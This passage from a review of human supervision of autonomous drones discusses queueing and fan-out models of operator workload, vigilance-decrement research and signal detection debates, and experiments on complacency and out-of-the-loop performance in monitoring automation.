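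Going from four drones to eight doubles utilisation, from 40 to 80 per cent, but more than triples the share of late events. Lateness depends on spare capacity, μ − λ, which falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The average time from arrival to completion rises from under two minutes to five. The operator is still idle for a fifth of the shift, but not when several drones need help at once.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse above 70 per cent utilisation. In this model, 70 per cent utilisation corresponds to seven drones, with 41 per cent of events handled late. Lateness rises faster with each added drone, with no abrupt change at 70 per cent, so the choice of limit depends on how many late interventions are acceptable.

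### Combining the two

The model represents underload by assuming that the operator with one drone has drifted to c = 1, while operators with four or eight drones stay at c = 0. The final column is the share of sensitive events that the operator notices multiplied by the share handled in time.

| Drones | Utilisation | Criterion | Sensitive events noticed | Events handled late | Noticed and handled in time |
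|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 50% | 7% | 47% |
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 84% | 17% | 70% |
| 8 | 80% | 0 | 84% | 55% | 38% |

The result looks like the inverted U, but only the fall on the right follows from the model. The low result for one drone comes entirely from the assumption about the criterion. If the criterion were c = 0, an operator with one drone would catch 78 per cent of sensitive events in time, and every added drone would lower that share.

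The rarity of morally sensitive events does not justify the assumption either. One event in 200 is sensitive however many drones there are, so the formula for the best criterion gives the same value for all three operators. The average time between sensitive events does change, from 33 hours with one drone to about four hours with eight. Any claim that long gaps make operators less ready to intervene has to be supported by a theory of attention or by experiments.

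Underload might not affect the criterion. An operator who stayed at c = 0 but looked away during two events in five would also notice about half of the sensitive ones. A new instruction about when to intervene would not help that operator.

The assumption matters a great deal for staffing. Eight drones would produce about 24 sensitive events in 100 hours. One operator would deal with 9 of them in time, and two operators with four drones each would deal with 17. Eight operators with one drone each would deal with 11 if underload raises their criterion and 19 if it does not. Cost aside, the case against giving each operator a single drone therefore depends on the raised criterion, which is the only number in the table without a derivation.

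### Testing the assumptions

Multiplying the two shares assumes that noticing and lateness are independent, so that a busy operator is slower but no less careful. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give a reason to doubt this. They model people who review AI-generated work while more of it piles up. Each minute spent on one item delays all the others, so a reviewer who wants to keep total costs down should check only those items whose risk of error exceeds a threshold:

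π* = θ / (κK)

Here θ is the value of the reviewer's time, κ is how effectively checking finds errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. Congestion raises θ and therefore the threshold. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the threshold rises from about 11 to 33 per cent as risky items become more common. The reviewer then lets more doubtful items through just when there are more of them. A shortage of time is enough to cause this, without any fatigue or bias.

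A drone operator who reacted in the same way might also be at c = 1 with eight drones, and would then catch only 23 per cent of sensitive events in time. However, an operator who demands more evidence in order to save time presumably spends less time on each event. If handling time halved, only 3 per cent of events would be late, and the operator would catch 49 per cent of sensitive events in time, compared with 38 per cent for the careful operator. Hurrying could therefore make an overloaded operator more or less effective, depending on how much time it saves and how many more events the operator misses.

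The model's handling times are also too uniform. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard result, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, to show that the average wait grows with the variability of handling times as well as with utilisation. With eight drones, an event waits four minutes on average before the operator turns to it, but it would wait only two if every event took exactly one minute. If one event in 200 is so sensitive that the operator can halt the drone quickly but then needs ten minutes on average to consult a commander and agree on a new route, the average wait for *all* events rises to about seven minutes. The model also treats arrivals as unrelated, although a crowd may walk through several drones' views together.

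The detection part of the model assumes that the two curves have equal spread, which is doubtful. According to *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, evidence often varies more when a target is present than when it is absent. This seems likely for moral events, since a child running towards a drone is much easier to recognise than a family hidden inside a building. If the curve for these events had one and a half times the spread of the other, the hit rate at c = 0 would be 75 per cent instead of 84.

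Another simplification is that the operator handles events in the order they arrive. If the operator could interrupt other work for a sensitive event, only about 5 per cent of such events would be handled late, even with eight drones. But the operator would have to know which events were sensitive before examining them, and the operator's job is to make that judgement.

Some designs give part of the sorting to the machines. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), robots decide whether to join the operator's queue by considering, among other things, the possible consequences of failing if they go ahead alone. In a moral event, failure may harm a bystander, and a robot that does not recognise the event cannot take that harm into account. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports simulations in which robots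 surveyed an area much faster with a scheduling algorithm than with first-in-first-out ordering. However, an algorithm chosen for how much area the robots cover could leave a slow moral decision until last.

Supervisors can also share a fleet. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) models remote supervisors of self-driving cars without a queue, so a car that needs supervision when everyone is busy goes unsupervised. With the drone figures, its formula predicts that 29 per cent of events go unsupervised when one person has four drones, but 15 per cent when two people share eight, because two people are less likely to both be busy than one person working alone. The gain would shrink if whoever was free had to spend time finding out what an unfamiliar drone had been doing.

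Some models assume that workload affects how the operator performs. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) describes one by Savla and Frazzoli in which handling time depends on how busy the operator has recently been. The best policy for keeping the task queue stable is to give an idle operator a new task only if recent utilisation is at or below a threshold. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) instead assumes an optimal utilisation, u_opt, and suggests a rest of τ ln(u/u_opt) when utilisation u is too high, where τ sets how quickly the effect of past activity on u fades.

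If τ were ten minutes and the optimum 60 per cent, an operator at 80 per cent would need to rest for almost three minutes, which is nearly the drone operator's whole time window. These policies can delay work for a busy operator but cannot create work for an underloaded one. They also concern how fast people handle tasks, so the higher criterion assumed for the single-drone operator cannot be derived from them.

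### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers usually start from a simpler model. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use "neglect time" to measure a robot's autonomy and "fan-out" as a measure of how little of the user's attention each robot takes. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, define fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate at once and relate it to how long a robot stays active and how long each interaction takes. In the version that Cummings and Mitchell use:

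fan-out = NT/IT + 1

NT is neglect time, which is how long the operator can ignore a vehicle before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and IT is how long the operator then needs to restore that performance. A drone that needs one minute of help in every ten has a neglect time of nine minutes, which gives a fan-out of ten. However, an operator can handle ten drones only if they need help strictly in turn. With random arrivals, ten drones would bring utilisation to 100 per cent and the queue would grow without limit. Even eight drones would leave more than half of the events late.

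Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time (WT) to the equation:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Part of this wait occurs because the operator is dealing with another vehicle, and the rest because the operator has not noticed that the vehicle needs help. If each drone waited thirty seconds in the queue and another minute unnoticed every time it needed help, capacity would fall from ten drones to fewer than five. Cummings and Mitchell stress that the equation gives only an upper limit. It also treats the wait as a fixed input, although waits get longer as vehicles are added.

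They estimated the waits in a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four uncrewed aircraft. Interactions averaged 81.5 seconds, waits in the queue 35.0 seconds, and waits due to lost situation awareness 263.7 seconds. Including waiting time reduced predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the decision support. The 36 per cent drop occurred with the most automated version, in which aircraft armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

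The long unnoticed waits are a problem for the simple queue, which assumes that a free operator turns to a new event at once. Cummings and Mitchell recorded lost awareness only when a vehicle needed help while the operator was doing nothing else. These waits were longer in the busier sessions, which fits an overloaded operator who has lost track better than a bored one, even though inactivity might suggest underload. With three people per version of the decision support, however, the result is weak evidence for either explanation.

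*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* seems to contradict this, since it finds that the maximum team size always equals or exceeds the fan-out estimate. But the two works measure capacity differently. The scheduling paper measures whether another robot could get more done without taking more human time, so a robot may be worth adding even if it often stands waiting. Cummings and Mitchell treat a wait as a possible cause of failure. Their approach suits moral supervision better, because a drone may be filming people while it waits for an answer.

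Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, also conclude that the earlier models overestimate capacity. Their model splits neglect time into the time a robot can manage alone and the time its supervisor *thinks* it can. This lets the model quantify complacency, in which a supervisor overestimates the robot and checks it too seldom.

Other estimates come directly from performance. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, report that operators did significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, and that air traffic studies found a similar limit. They present the missile result as an example of the Yerkes-Dodson curve, though it shows only the falling side because nobody in that comparison supervised fewer than eight missiles.

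All the fan-out models assume that a vehicle needs help only when its performance drops below some threshold. A drone that flies low over civilians may be following its plan perfectly, so by the usual measure its neglect time is still running and the operator could leave it alone. To apply these models to moral supervision, a designer would have to end the neglect time when the civilians come into view, which requires someone or something to recognise why they matter.

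## Laboratory studies of watching for rare signals

In the model, the operator with one drone misses events because a quiet shift has made them reluctant to intervene. Psychologists have studied the effects of long watches since the Second World War, when British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which appeared on radar as small blips. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the National Academies' *Workload Transition*, the radar operators were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. Noyes's short history of the subject adds that they worked eight-hour shifts and began missing many targets fairly early on. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

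### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth built a laboratory version of the operators' task and published his results in 1948. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface like a clock hand, one equal step every second. Participants had to report the occasional double jump, when the pointer skipped a step. These signals occurred 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements.

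Among participants who watched for two hours, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour and then declined more gradually, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Since most of the loss came early, cutting the watch to one hour would have helped much less than cutting it to thirty minutes. Participants who rested for half an hour after their first thirty minutes recovered completely.

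Mackworth also tried telling people when to be alert. Some had a second display that showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone after an hour, and were warned to expect more signals there. They did no better. Others waited for telephone instructions while they watched. They did worse overall, but improved sharply after a call encouraged them to try harder. The call may have helped more by interrupting them than by encouraging them. Either way, a drone operator who knows that a district is dangerous may still need something to break up the watch.

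### What makes the decline worse

Later experiments confirmed the early drop. In many tasks the decline is complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15. The starting level varies a good deal. In 1963, Jerison and Pickett compared three curves from different laboratories. Detection began at about 67 to 85 per cent of signals and ended at about 50 to 75 per cent, although all three tasks had roughly 30 signals an hour.

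*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that several investigators consider the event rate the most important influence on performance. An event is anything the observer has to check, whether or not it turns out to be a signal. When events come faster, people detect fewer signals and their performance declines more steeply, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Irregular timing also makes people worse, because they cannot rest briefly between events. Both findings suggest that a drone operator will find a crowded market harder to watch than an empty road, even if both contain equally few people of interest.

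Faint signals are easier to miss, and people detect signals better the longer they last, up to about four seconds. In one experiment with sounds, raising the volume halfway through the session improved detection for the rest of it. People generally do better with sounds than with images, partly because they can miss an image by looking away from the screen.

Observers also do worse when they cannot predict when or where a signal will appear. If some parts of a display produce more signals than others, they favour those parts. This is sensible when all signals matter equally, but a drone operator who concentrates on the main road could miss a family crossing a field.

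Signals are harder to detect when the observer has to rely on memory. An observer looking for the larger of two circles can compare them on the screen, but one who sees a single circle has to remember its usual size. Faster events, irregular timing and uncertainty about location all impair performance more when the task relies on memory.

The evidence on complex displays conflicts. Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once and found that performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, but their participants missed signals throughout. Steady performance over time therefore does not mean that a supervisor is performing well.

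### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses

Researchers disagree about whether observers lose sensitivity or raise their criterion as a watch goes on. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the disagreement to 1963, when two teams applied signal detection theory to long watches. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers raised their criterion, although hits did not fall in their experiment. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who had people watch for brief pauses in a moving clock hand, found that sensitivity fell.

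Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity declines only when events come fast and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard. He played listeners either bursts of noise, a few of which contained a tone, or a series of tones, a few of which were slightly louder. Hits and false alarms fell in both tasks, whether there were 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Sensitivity fell only when listeners had to detect the louder tones at the faster rate.

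In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority, with an average effect size of 0.73. The effect of event rate depended on the kind of signal as well as on memory demands.

In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts. If observers adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal in an easy task, their hits can fall substantially, but their false alarms are already so rare that they can barely fall. Calculated sensitivity then drops even if real sensitivity has not changed.

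To test this, Thomson and colleagues showed people a series of words and asked them to respond to any that named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For another, some named creatures without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets and produced more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to decline in both groups when the calculation included every word. When it included only the targets and the creatures without four legs, the criterion still rose but sensitivity did not fall.

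Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of the research and theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson, Besner, and Smilek*, dispute the argument's theory and methods. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that it ignores large parts of the literature. They also consider it unwarranted to reject sensitivity losses in all vigilance tasks, but they accept that the artefact is real. In one large data set, the sensitivity loss appeared only in people whose false-alarm rate was close to zero from the start.

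Observers may also stop attending for a moment. Someone who looks away or daydreams responds to nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall. The usual formulas can then give a lower sensitivity and a higher criterion even if neither has actually changed.

*Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* (Haubert, Walsh and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this effect could be. Participants watched a simplified radar display for 40 minutes and pressed a key when two jets were on a collision course, which happened in 3.3 per cent of displays. From the first ten minutes to the third ten minutes, d′ fell from 3.88 to 3.13 and c rose from 0.22 to 0.48. Those averages correspond to a fall in the hit rate from about 96 to 86 per cent, with false alarms at about 2 per cent throughout.

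If the observers' sensitivity and criterion stayed the same but they took in only nine displays out of ten, hits would again fall to 86 per cent. The formulas would then give a d′ of about 3.3 and a c of about 0.56. Such lapses alone could therefore account for most of the apparent loss of sensitivity.

Haubert and colleagues interpret their results as a real decline in the ability to tell the displays apart. They also found that in the second half of the session, a brain response to the signals was weaker and began later. Lapses of attention during some displays would weaken the average response, but they do not explain the delay as easily.

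### Evidence from psychometric curves

Researchers can vary signal strength to distinguish three reasons people miss signals: a higher criterion for responding, lower sensitivity, and lapses of attention. A psychometric curve plots the share of "signal" responses against signal strength. A higher criterion shifts the curve toward stronger signals, because people need a stronger signal before they respond. Lower sensitivity flattens the curve. Lapses lower its upper end, because an inattentive observer misses even an obvious signal.

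McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the first and last blocks of a visual task done by 99 young adults and found evidence for all three changes. Later work has supported only two of them consistently:

- Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, repeated the test online. They found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a higher criterion, but only "anecdotal" evidence (the weakest grade) of lower sensitivity.
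- Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reanalysed data from the task with displaced arrows and countdowns. The criterion and the lapse rate changed, and evidence of lapses replaced what had looked like a loss of sensitivity.
- Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, attribute most of the decrement to the same two changes in a preregistered replication.

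*Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (Gyles, 2023) also reports a change in the guess rate, which is how often people respond "signal" regardless of what is on the screen. This three-part result came from a smaller sample than that of Román-Caballero and colleagues, who had data from 553 people. Hemmerich and colleagues likewise conclude in their review that only the criterion and lapses have held up as robust predictors. However, these studies cover a few tasks and do not rule out a loss of sensitivity in the fast, memory-dependent tasks where Parasuraman found one.

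The distinction affects the drone model, in which an operator with one drone was assumed to have a criterion of 1 instead of 0. In Haubert and colleagues' task, the criterion rose about a quarter as much. With a criterion of 0.26, the operator with one drone would notice 77 per cent of sensitive events and deal with 72 per cent in time, compared with 70 per cent for an operator with four drones. If the operator instead kept a criterion of 0 and missed one event in ten through lapses, they would deal with 71 per cent in time. In both cases, the model's large drop in performance from underload disappears.

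This comparison may understate how poorly an operator would perform on a quiet shift, because Haubert and colleagues' participants saw a display every two seconds and a signal about once a minute, whereas the model's operator waits 33 hours on average between sensitive events. The experiment also doesn't show that a busier operator would avoid the decline, since higher event rates usually make it steeper. Laboratory evidence supports the direction of the assumption about the criterion, but gives little reason to think that adding drones would correct the criterion.

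### When signals are rare from the start

When signals are rare, people can also miss a larger share of them from the start of a watch. In the search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, for example, the miss rate more than quadrupled. This prevalence effect is an effect on overall performance, so it can be large even if people do not get worse during the session.

Baddeley and Colquhoun found a similar pattern in 1969. They showed a row of six discs every two seconds, and sometimes one disc was slightly larger than the others. The proportion of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2 to 36 per cent across conditions. Hits and false alarms both rose as targets became more common, which suggests a lower criterion. Sensitivity did not change over the session, but the criterion rose a little, especially when targets were rare.

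The psychologist Angus Craig proposed that the decrement occurs as people learn how rare the signals are. They start an experiment expecting more signals than it contains, so they respond too often at first. They then adjust by responding less, and some of the responses they drop would have been hits. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this adjustment.

If Craig is right, part of the decrement occurs because novices are still learning how rare signals are. Experienced baggage screeners already know that weapons are rare, so they may begin a shift with the high criterion that a laboratory participant takes half an hour to reach. Their detection rate would then be low but stable, and an employer who compared the start and end of each shift would not notice the problem. The mammography readers who did not get worse over time could in principle have had this problem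 too, because a stable detection rate does not show how many cancers they missed.

Several studies in *Vigilance and Target Detection* also found that people who trained with frequent signals later did better than those who trained with rare ones, whether test signals were frequent or rare. But when targets are rare, security screeners never look at some objects, and a greater willingness to respond cannot make up for that.

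### Does the laboratory create the decline?

The way experimenters design their tasks gives some support to Hancock's charge that they create the decrement. Signal detection analysis works best when observers make a reasonable number of false alarms, so researchers have chosen harder discriminations or asked for a confidence rating after every event. Klein and Feltmate acknowledge that such methods conflict with the real situations that prompted the research. Jerison made a similar objection in 1977, after the psychologist Don Norman suggested changing the task to induce more false alarms. Jerison thought the change might remove the features that made the task suitable for studying sustained attention.

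The results of Adams and colleagues also partly support the objection. People watched for hours with little decline, using displays more complicated than a single clock hand. The mammography study supports it too, and its participants were professionals doing work that matters. Both studies suggest that the steep early drop is not inevitable when there is more to look at or more at stake.

In defense of the laboratory work, the problem it studies came from radar patrols, and Haubert and colleagues cite reports of a decrement in air traffic control, power transmission, nuclear plants, security-camera monitoring and airport baggage screening. But the name of a workplace is weak evidence of realism. Their own experiment used the "Hitchcock Air Traffic Controller Task", in which the jets are white line segments and the city is a red disc.

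Johnson and McMenemy tested American soldiers on a task closer to real work. The soldiers stood in a simulated foxhole for three hours, watched for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops, and fired a rifle simulator when they saw one. They took longer to detect targets as time passed, and their predominant mood changed from vigour to fatigue. Johnson and McMenemy suggested limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. The study is good evidence that performance can decline in a realistic task, but the danger was simulated, and slower detection is less serious than a miss if there is time to respond.

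Some animals also show the decline, which makes it harder to attribute to how people feel about taking part in an experiment. Over three periods of about four minutes each, the detection rate fell from about 57 to 40 per cent in jumping spiders and from about 80 to 70 per cent in humans. Caffeine reduced the spiders' decline. Dolphins, however, kept detecting target tones for at least 120 hours, possibly because they can sleep with one half of the brain at a time. The animals were also in experiments, so these results do not show how large the decline would be in ordinary life.

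Hancock's objection therefore casts more doubt on the size and timing of the laboratory decline than on its existence. It also gives little reassurance about rare events at work. In an experiment, the researcher knows how many signals there were and can count the misses. A drone operator's employer may never learn that civilians were in view, so a lack of reported misses could mean either that there were none or that the misses went undetected.

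### Signals that need interpretation

Some morally sensitive events should be easier to perceive than laboratory signals because they last longer. Haubert and colleagues showed each radar display for 300 milliseconds, so even a brief lapse could cause a miss, whereas civilians might remain in a drone's view for forty seconds. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals remain available, which suggests that a short lapse would usually delay the operator in noticing the people, not make the operator miss them entirely. This is less reassuring if a supervisor stops paying attention for a minute, or if the event has a window of only a few seconds.

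Recognising the moral issue is further from these experiments, since participants don't need an opinion about whether double jumps matter. See and colleagues distinguished sensory signals, such as a brighter light, from cognitive ones, such as a particular digit among blurred digits, but finding a zero still involves a fixed rule. Thomson and colleagues' task comes closer because people had to understand each word, although everyone could still agree on the right answer, which depended on whether a creature has four legs.

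See and colleagues' analysis found that, when signals had to be compared with memory, faster events greatly increased the loss of sensitivity for sensory signals but slightly reduced it for cognitive ones. A drone operator's work resembles a task with memory demands, because the operator compares what is on the screen with remembered instructions and values. Given the mixed results for such tasks, the analysis does not support the inference that the operator will lose sensitivity fastest over a busy street.

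Practice may also help less with moral events. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could detect signals almost automatically, after which they showed no vigilance decrement. An operator could probably learn to spot human figures this way, but is much less likely to learn to recognise moral issues automatically, because the next one may involve a locked door or an ambulance parked in an unusual place.

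The finding about lapses should carry over best, since an operator who is not looking will miss a group of civilians as surely as a double jump. The finding about the criterion is harder to apply. After hours of seeing drones film pedestrians without any complaint, an operator may stop intervening because they want stronger evidence that someone's privacy is at risk, or because they have come to think that filming pedestrians is acceptable. The log would show the same fall in interventions in either case. To determine whether misses had risen, a researcher would first have to decide which of the filmed pedestrians had warranted an intervention.

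## Experiments on monitoring automation, from the laboratory to the road

Mackworth's observers only had to watch a pointer, whereas a supervisor has to notice when a machine that usually does its job well fails to do so. The machine's good record gives the supervisor reason to expect that nothing will go wrong, and the supervisor stops practising the work they would have to take over.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined both overload and underload in a short paper about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate every task they can and leave the rest to the operators. Operators then also have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both of these tasks.

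Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, whereas a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After monitoring for a long time, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had learned through manual control, which later generations would not have.

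A person also needs time to understand what a process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. Someone who has to take over at once must make decisions with very little information, and can use wider knowledge of the plant only after stopping to check and think. A drone operator with a forty-second window doesn't have time to do so.

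She made an even stronger claim about monitoring, concluding from vigilance research that even highly motivated people can watch something effectively for only about half an hour if very little happens. This overstates the evidence, since people in the experiments described earlier usually detected at least half of the signals at the end of a long watch. But she was probably right that employers cannot fix the problem by making operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

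One of Bainbridge's ironies applies less to moral supervision than to process plants. Plant operators have to check the decisions of a computer installed because it decides better than they do. In moral supervision, designers keep a person in the system because they do not trust the machine's moral judgement. But the loss of practice may be worse in moral supervision. A plant operator can rehearse a shutdown on a simulator and see whether it worked, while a drone operator who makes one moral decision a week may never find out whether it was right.

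### Three explanations

Bainbridge based her argument on engineering practice and other people's studies. Later experiments suggest three reasons why people monitor automation badly. Their attention may drift, as it does in a plain vigilance task. They may show complacency, trusting the automation too much and checking it too seldom. They may also have lost track of what the system is doing, which makes them slow to understand a failure even after they notice it.

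These explanations lead to different predictions. Drifting attention should get worse with time, even if the supervisor has no other work. Complacency should depend on how the automation has behaved so far and on what else the supervisor could be doing. Lost situation awareness should mainly make the supervisor's decisions slower or worse after they have noticed a problem.

### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

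*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known evidence of complacency, from two experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator. Participants used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at the right level. Meanwhile, a computer monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and the computer missed some. Participants had ten seconds to notice each missed fault and press a key. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design in detail.

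For some participants, the computer caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9. For the others, its reliability alternated between those two levels from one block to the next. All participants completed twelve blocks over four sessions.

The two groups were about equally good at detecting faults the computer missed in the first block, but the variable-reliability group did significantly better in the next eleven. Its detection rate exceeded 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low. When the computer corrected no faults in the last two blocks, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up.

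Trust based on the computer's record does not fully explain these results. People whose computer missed 7 faults in every block should have learned to check the gauges more than people whose computer missed 2, yet the two subgroups did not differ significantly. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people settle on a fixed view of a device that always behaves the same way, even if it behaves badly. However, the constant-reliability group was small, so the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate difference between the two subgroups.

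The instructions may also have contributed to the neglect. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would monitor the gauges, but also to catch whatever it missed. A participant who rarely checked the gauges was therefore partly doing as instructed. The instructions cannot explain why the variable-reliability group did better, since both groups received the same ones.

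When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected the faults that the automation missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Underload and drifting attention do not easily explain this result, because removing the other tasks should have made both worse. The result fits complacency, which depends on competing work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency also occurs in experts and that simple practice does not overcome it.

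Still, even the more reliable computer missed a fault every five minutes on average, so these participants had far more to detect than an operator on a quiet shift. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had the automation fail only once. People who had other tasks were more likely to miss the failure, especially if it came late in the session. Competing tasks therefore impair monitoring even when failures are rare, and the effect of timing suggests that attention also declines over time.

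### A warning system that missed two conflicts

Thackray and Touchstone (1989) reported a null result in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, but their experiment shows both complacency and drift. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to notice when two on the same path were at the same altitude. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced such pairs, and the other half had to find them all themselves. The aid caught 22 of the 24 pairs but missed one in the first half-hour and one near the end, both of which were heading for a collision.

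The students with the aid noticed 35 of the 40 conflicts that it missed, and the students without it noticed 36 of the same 40. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that detection was just as good with the aid as without it. The result looks different when the first and last conflicts are separated:

| | First conflict the aid missed | Last conflict the aid missed |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the aid | 20 of 20 noticed, after 28.2 seconds on average | 15 of 20 noticed, after 26.0 seconds on average |
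| Students without the aid | 20 of 20 noticed, after 14.1 seconds on average | 16 of 20 noticed, after 23.9 seconds on average |

Students with the aid took twice as long as the others to notice the first conflict, a significant difference, and some of them took a very long time. This looks like complacency, since nobody had been watching for long and the aid had not yet missed anything. At the last conflict, both groups missed more and took about equally long. This looks like drifting attention, which affected students with and without the aid. The aid seems to have stopped making a difference mainly because the unaided students had become slower.

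The experiment counted a conflict as noticed if a student responded within 90 seconds, so a delay of 14 seconds did not affect the detection rate. The same delay would matter in a shorter window, such as the 40 seconds in the earlier drone example. That operator needs 25 seconds to act after noticing the civilians, so the command arrives just in time if noticing takes 14 seconds, but 13 seconds late if it takes 28.

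### Out of the loop

An operator who detects a failure must then intervene, and people whom automation has reduced to watching do this more slowly or less well than people who have been doing the work. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) studied it in a navigation task where an expert system, a program that applies stored expert knowledge, took over different amounts of the decision-making and then failed.

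People with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control lost less awareness. Their understanding of the situation suffered more than their perception of it. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a program choose a route can see the same information without working out what it means, which they would have to do if they were choosing the route themselves.

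This is the clearest evidence that lost awareness differs from the other two explanations. A person who had merely stopped looking should have perceived less as well as understood less. The result also suggests a problem for moral supervision that an attention check would not reveal. An operator could correctly report that a drone is flying low over a courtyard with six people in it without having considered why the drone is there or what it will do next.

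Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a control task into four jobs: monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty people performed the task with different combinations of these jobs automated. Automating the last job helped most while the automation worked, but people who no longer carried out the task themselves recovered less well when it failed.

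The "human moral decision maker" design proposed by van der Waa and colleagues similarly removes people from routine work, but the consequences may be less severe. Participants in the experiments had to continue a demanding task by hand after the failure, while a drone operator may only have to send a command to climb. The operator does not need to fly the drone well, but still has to know enough about the mission to decide whether it should climb.

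It is less clear how long someone has to be out of the loop before they get worse at a task. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people did a task by hand for ten minutes, handed it to the computer for ten, and then took it back. They performed about as well afterwards as before. The groups had only six people each, and the tasks were simple, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. This is compatible with Bainbridge's argument, since she was worried about skills that operators no longer use in their daily work, not about ten-minute breaks.

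It may help to leave people a part of the job that matters. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots flew a simulator while tracking a course, monitoring a display and dealing with targets. When the computer found and identified the targets, the pilots responded faster to the display if they released the weapons themselves than if the computer did. However, the releases were frequent and predictable, and the experiment did not test whether the pilots had selected the right targets. The result is therefore weak evidence about operators who only occasionally have to make a moral decision.

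### Degrees of automation

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled data from 18 experiments to look for a general rule about how much to automate. It used a scheme that divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises when a machine takes on later stages, or does more within a stage. A drone that highlights a person on the screen has a lower degree of automation than one that decides to follow them.

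With higher degrees of automation, people and machines performed routine work better and the people usually had less work to do, but situation awareness declined and performance after a failure got worse. The harm seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. If this is right, a designer who wants operators to still be able to intervene should let drones point out people who may need protection, but be more careful about letting the drones choose how to respond.

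The boundary is more useful than a general warning that automation has drawbacks, because designers can use it to decide how far to automate. It does not quite agree with Endsley and Kaber's finding that recovery suffered when people no longer *carried out* actions themselves. Both findings could be correct if several kinds of involvement help people stay prepared. The disagreement could also reflect differences between the tasks, since a meta-analysis of 18 experiments cannot cover many combinations of tasks and degrees of automation.

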